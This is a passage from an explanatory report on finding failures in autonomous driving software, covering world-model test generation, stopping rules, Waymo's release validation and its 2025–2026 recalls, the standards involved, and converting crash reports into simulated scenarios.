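The failure counts in *WM-Cov* come from two other collections. One contains 230 collisions and 989 cases of hard braking from TeraSim and SUMO logs. Of these 1,219 events, Cui and colleagues labelled 230 as valid failures, 299 as valid but merely dangerous, and 690 (57%) as artefacts. Since there were as many collisions as valid failures, it seems that every collision counted as a valid failure and that all the artefacts were hard braking. If so, a tester who counted only collisions would have found the same number of valid failures without an audit. A stricter rule about fault might also reject some collisions, such as the rear-end crash described above.

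Cui and colleagues built the second collection to imitate the output of a world model, with valid failures, near misses, duplicates and artefacts. They then compared ways of choosing 100 events from each collection.

| How the events were chosen | Logs: valid failures | Logs: artefacts or invalid | Imitation: valid failures | Imitation: artefacts or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 15 | 55 | 71 | 7 |
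| Highest risk score | 100 | 0 | 61 | 25 |
| Widest coverage | 17 | 58 | 47 | 2 |
| WM-Cov's combined score | 99 | 0 | 76 | 0 |

Choosing the riskiest events worked perfectly on the logs but covered a much narrower range of situations. On the imitation collection, it selected more than three times as many artefacts as random choice. Choosing the riskiest events will favour a generator's errors if those errors tend to look dangerous. In a further test with artificial mixtures, artefacts made up 10% of one collection but about 26% of its 100 riskiest events.

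WM-Cov's combined score selected no artefacts in either collection, but this is weak evidence that it can recognise them. The score subtracts points for artefact risk, and Cui and colleagues assigned high artefact risk to events they had already classed as artefacts or invalid. The experiment shows how to use these labels once they exist, but producing them is the difficult part.

### Who decides what is valid?

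To check their labels, Cui and colleagues audited 141 events using written rules and reviewed the disagreements themselves. The labels agreed exactly in 41% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28. Most disagreements were about duplicates, and the audit identified artefacts without error. But the reviewers were on the team that proposed the method, so an independent group might label some events differently.

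Uncertainty about duplicates can make the number of valid failures uncertain without affecting precision. If 56 of the 76 valid failures in the last row of the table were duplicates, 20 would remain, and precision would still be 1.00 because there are no artefacts.

Disagreement about plausibility can reverse a comparison between generators. Suppose a second reviewer rejects 40 of Generator B's 60 valid failures because the other cars braked harder than real brakes allow. B then has 20 valid failures, fewer than A's 30, and its precision falls from 0.86 to 0.29. A report should therefore include the labelling rules and show how the result changes under stricter and looser versions of them.

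Fixed rules are more consistent than human judgement but can discard real failures. In the *NVIDIA OmniDreams* comparison, collisions and road departures counted only if the car was within 4 metres of its recorded path. This kept the reconstructed scenes reliable but excluded any crash that happened after the car had strayed farther from that path.

Another option is to repeat the test outside the generated world. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares how the same robot control software fails in a world model and in a reference simulator or on a physical robot. Oefinger and colleagues would accept a world model's test results as safety evidence only with a way to separate the generator's failures from the driver's and a measured match between simulated and real results. They note that the real failure data needed to separate generator failures from driver failures are scarce.

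### When to stop

Cui and colleagues also propose a rule for ending a campaign. The tester looks at the most recent episodes, for example the last 50, and stops when all of these conditions hold:

- valid coverage has almost stopped growing
- almost no new valid failure modes have appeared
- the confidence interval for the failure probability is narrow enough
- the share of artefacts is below a set limit, and no required condition lacks evidence

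On the imitation collection, selection by the combined score reached its stopping point after 66 events, compared with 109 when the aim was only to widen coverage. This demonstration applied the conditions on coverage, failure modes and artefacts, but not the one on uncertainty. With 66 random episodes, a 95% interval for the failure probability could be as wide as 24 percentage points. The selection also favoured high-risk events, so the failure rate among the 66 would be a poor estimate of that probability.

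A quiet period can also happen by chance. If a failure mode occurs on average once in 200 episodes, a run of 50 episodes has a 78% chance of missing it. A longer window reduces this risk but needs more episodes, and it doesn't help if the generator cannot produce the failure.

### Crashes that the generator leaves out

World models can also generate safe endings for real crashes. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison used world models to continue 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents from half a second before impact. Vista produced a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. Often the generated car left its intended path, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In some videos, the other road user vanished.

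The researchers blame the training data, in which dangerous situations almost always end safely. When they trained a model on accident videos as well, it produced the collision in 86% of cases. It also produced false collisions in 8% of ordinary clips from the accident collection and in at most 1% of clips from a standard driving dataset. People watched every video to decide whether it showed a collision.

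Even a low rate of false collisions is a problem when real ones are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 episodes should end in a crash, and these rates still apply. The retrained model would show about 9 of the 10. With a false-collision rate of 8%, it would also show about 79 false crashes, so only about one in ten of the crashes it showed would be real. With a rate of 1%, it would show about 10 false crashes, and just under half of the total would be real.

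Valid-evidence precision doesn't measure how many real crashes a generator misses. A generator that shows one of the ten real crashes and no false ones scores 1.00. To find the other nine, a tester could steer the generator towards failures described in text, as *StressDream* (2026) does. Steered crashes still need a validity check, because the tester asked the generator to produce them.

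## Safety validation at a robotaxi company, and failures found on the road

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs a driverless taxi service in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Before each software release, Waymo has to decide whether its tests have found enough failures. Driving on public roads then reveals some failures that the tests missed. Waymo must report safety defects to regulators, so outsiders can follow several of these cases almost day by day.

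### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo combines simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads. Much of the simulation starts from recorded drives. The new software takes over the car partway through a recording, and the simulator computes what happens next. This lets engineers test a release on situations the fleet has already met. But if the new software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the other road users in the recording don't react, so the simulator has to replace them with models of how people drive.

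In staged collision-avoidance tests, where another road user creates a sudden hazard, Waymo compares its software with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road. For example, a model driver who is travelling at 20 metres per second, reacts after one second and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop. If an obstacle appears 50 metres ahead, the model driver avoids it, and the software should too. If it appears 30 metres ahead, both will hit it, and the tester can compare how hard each one hits. This comparison reduces the false rejections described at the start.

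Waymo also generates scenarios that its fleet has rarely or never encountered. In February 2026 it announced a world model for this purpose. The model is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and produces both camera images and laser-scanner data.

Waymo defines hazards and sets acceptance criteria for them to turn test results into a decision. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) explains that the values for these criteria are predictions until the software is on the road. Monitoring then shows whether the cars meet the metrics Waymo based its approval on, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). A Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can restrict where the cars drive, and a Safety Board decides on recalls.

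Waymo does not appear to have published the thresholds a release must meet, how many scenarios it runs, or how many failures each kind of test finds. Outsiders can therefore follow the reasoning behind a release but cannot check the result.

Waymo's researchers have, however, published a measure of search efficiency. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that concentrates on conditions where the car may perform poorly while estimating the rate of adverse events. Aman Sinha, the first author, had earlier led the work on neural bridge sampling. On data from real driving, the method found 10 times as many issues as either random testing or importance sampling. The variance of its rate estimates was one-fifteenth that of random testing and one-sixth that of importance sampling. Since variance is inversely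 proportional to the number of tests, these figures correspond to acceleration factors of about 15 and 6.

These gains are small compared with the factors in the thousands reported elsewhere, but one of the two baselines was already efficient. As with the study of Torc's truck planner, the result shows that a company has tried such a search on its own data, but not how much the search contributes to release decisions.

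### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. This is the first known case in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency.

A software update had caused the problem. Waymo's cars have long had features that stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The features had worked with the old predictions, but with the new ones the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the school bus's way and should move, which was dangerous.

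Waymo says its own monitoring identified the September event. The public learned of the problem from a media report about an incident in Atlanta the same day, in which a car drove around a bus while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

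Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and all affected cars had it by 17 November, 56 days after the first known event. Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents of Waymo taxis passing school buses, five of them after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix. But Education Week (2026) reports that the district's bus-mounted cameras had recorded 23 incidents by late January, and that violations continued after the recall.

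At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board, describes a case from 12 January 2026. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally during that stop. Testing the driving software alone would not have revealed the car's failure, because it depended on the assistant's answer.

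Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the fix was complete. Most incidents could have come after the fix even if it helped, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. For example, if there had been 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in the 36 school weeks after it, the weekly number would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.8. The real total is not public.

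Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The 12 earlier citations came within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. If schools were open for roughly 20 of the weeks since March, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15 citations a week, less than a tenth of the earlier rate. This is good evidence that citations became rarer, but weaker evidence that illegal passes did, because a citation requires someone to record the incident and the police to act on it.

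### Closed freeway lanes and flooded roads

The second failure also returned after a software fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases from April and May 2026 in which Waymo cars entered construction zones on freeways. In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp closure signs. On a single day in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes because the software prioritised avoiding other hazards or did not recognise the construction zone.

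Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. It updated the software between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and made them slow down when they might be in one.

Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). That is 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days of the spring series. The daily rate was similar, but the number of freeway miles driven in each period is not public, so the risk per mile may have changed.

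California banned Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November, and the company then stopped driving on freeways everywhere. According to Paoletto, Waymo said that the 9 November incident involved no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the state to resume service. A new recall covered all 4,488 vehicles and had no final remedy at the end of November.

Waymo restricted driving much sooner in a third case. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo acted on the same day to stop its cars from using such roads in risky weather. The final remedy was still in development in May.

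| Failure | First known event | Interim limits on driving | Software fix complete | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | None listed in the recall report | After 56 days | Further incidents |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 11 April 2026 | April and May 2026 | After 79 days | 11 further incidents by 9 November |
| Entering flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Not complete in May | Not applicable |

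A restriction on driving can take effect within hours because nobody has to find the cause of the failure first. It protects the public, but the company still has to repair the fault in the software before lifting the restriction.

### Counting what validation missed

The research described so far measures how many failures a method finds. These recalls suggest measuring how many it misses:

share missed = failure modes first found on the road ÷ all failure modes found, before or after release

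If a year of testing finds 97 failure modes and 3 more appear on the road, testing missed 3% of the total. Software companies use a similar measure for bugs that reach their customers. Finding the same failure many times raises a campaign's failure rate but does not reduce the share missed.

Outsiders can't calculate this share for Waymo, because the number of failures found before release is not public, but they can estimate how far the fleet drove with a known fault. From mid-September to 17 November 2025, the fleet drove about 18 million miles, most of them with the school-bus fault. The 12 citations came over about 14 million of those miles, or about one every 1.2 million. With random driving, a tester would need about 3.6 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event that rare.

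Targeted testing might have found the school-bus fault without a sophisticated search. If a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, it would have received a citation in about 0.8% of encounters, and about 360 realistic simulated encounters would have given a 95% chance of reproducing the fault. This assumes that the simulated bus and traffic trigger the same wrong prediction and that the oracle counts an illegal pass as a failure. None of the school-bus or construction-zone incidents in these two recall reports involved a collision, so a test that counted only collisions would have missed them all.

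One weakness of the share missed is that it depends on how the tester groups failures. The 13 construction-zone entries could count as 13 failures, as two patterns (missed signs in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area) or as the one defect in the recall. Another is that the share falls if the company drives less or looks less carefully, because it then finds fewer failures.

Independent observers can help with the last problem. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. The same method works for incidents. Suppose Austin's bus cameras recorded 20 incidents and Waymo's monitoring recorded 15, with 12 in both sets. Waymo caught 12 of the cameras' 20, which suggests that it notices 60% of all incidents. Its 15 would then represent a total of 25, including two that neither observer recorded. The estimate assumes that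 the two observers miss incidents independently. If both tend to miss the same kind, the true total is higher.

### Few serious crashes, repeated violations

Despite these recalls, Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. According to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, the company had driven more than 170 million autonomous miles by June 2026 and put its rate of crashes with serious or worse injuries at one-thirteenth of the human rate. Rivers cites a newer company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes, or one-twentieth of the human rate. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo put its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians at one-twelfth of the human rate.

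These figures come from the company itself, and they depend on how well the human baseline matches the roads and conditions in which its cars drive. They also cover too few miles to establish whether the cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers. At the human fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 170 million miles would produce about 1.9 deaths on average, so an agent exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 16% chance of driving that far without a death.

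TNW argues that Waymo is expanding faster than its software can learn to handle unusual situations, and that a service unable to detect construction zones reliably was not ready for freeways. California's regulator called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard because people work in those zones. The crash record doesn't refute this objection, because a car can crash less often than human drivers do and still have a specific fault that endangers schoolchildren or road workers. If that fault has not yet injured anyone, it does not affect the injury rate. A list of violations also does not show that the cars are more dangerous overall than human drivers.

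### What standards and regulators ask for

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. Scenario tests are part of that evidence. The developer has to explain why the scenarios cover the conditions in which the car will drive, and keep checking the argument against events on the road. The standard doesn't set a percentage of scenarios to cover or a minimum search efficiency.

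ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The developer has to show that the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable and look for unknown ones until the remaining risk is low enough. The developer sets its own targets, so the standard contains no general coverage or efficiency figure either. The distinction between known and unknown can be hard to apply, as it was when an update made stopped school buses, a familiar scenario, hazardous in a way Waymo had not anticipated.

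The UN's Regulation 157 requires that automated lane keeping systems cause no collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains how a tester can use traffic statistics to decide which scenarios are foreseeable, then compare the system with what a human driver could manage. The safety case must also address coverage, but there is no fixed percentage to meet. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles, likewise requires the absence of unreasonable risk and uses human driving as the baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds that both regulations leave it unclear how to handle aspects of safety beyond accident statistics. A school-bus violation without a crash would be one example.

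U.S. regulators acted on Waymo's failures after they happened, through recalls, investigations and California's power to restrict where the cars drive. Since 2021, federal rules have also required companies to report crashes. None of these measures specifies how much of the range of possible scenarios a company must test.

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, found no generally effective way to decide when a system is safe enough and few public benchmarks for comparing systems. Participants could produce more test results but had trouble deciding when the results justified a release.

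### Turning crash reports into tests

Once a failure has happened on the road, developers can at least test for it. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, June 2026) describes a method for converting the crash reports companies file with NHTSA into simulated scenarios.

They started with 2,295 crashes. They removed reports with redacted descriptions, which left 1,911, and then kept only the 235 crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning left or right. Each report has a written description and standard entries, such as the type of road and whether there was a construction zone. A clustering algorithm used both to sort the crashes into 20 groups, so that the tests would include rare kinds of crash.

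A language model, GPT-5.2, then produced one scenario per group in three steps:

1. It rewrote the description, leaving out irrelevant details and changing anything the simulator could not reproduce.
2. It converted the text into settings such as speeds, starting distances and the other vehicle's behaviour.
3. If the first run did not end in a collision, it adjusted the settings to bring the vehicles closer together.

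Parashar and Fan tested the Intelligent Driver Model in MetaDrive. Of the 20 scenarios, 17 fully matched the standard entries for their group. Four of the 20 ended in a collision on the first run, and the adjustment reduced the smallest gap in 14 of the other 16.

All four of those collisions occurred in scenarios with a construction zone, including one where the language model had added the zone by mistake. Only 9 of the 235 crash reports mention a construction zone, so a random sample of 20 would often have included none. This result supports testing rare groups separately, but it is not evidence about Waymo's software. Parashar and Fan found that the Intelligent Driver Model reacted less to cones than to cars.

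The study has no random baseline, so its four collisions in 20 tests don't give an acceleration factor. The scenarios also follow real crashes less closely than the method's purpose suggests. The language model replaced crashes that were irrelevant to the tested car, such as those in which another driver hit it from behind. For one group, it invented the events because the reports contained no useful description.

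A larger gap is that a crash database would not include failures that caused no collision, such as the school-bus and construction-zone incidents in Waymo's recall reports. To turn those failures into tests, a developer would have to start from recall reports, police citations and recordings such as those from Austin's bus cameras.
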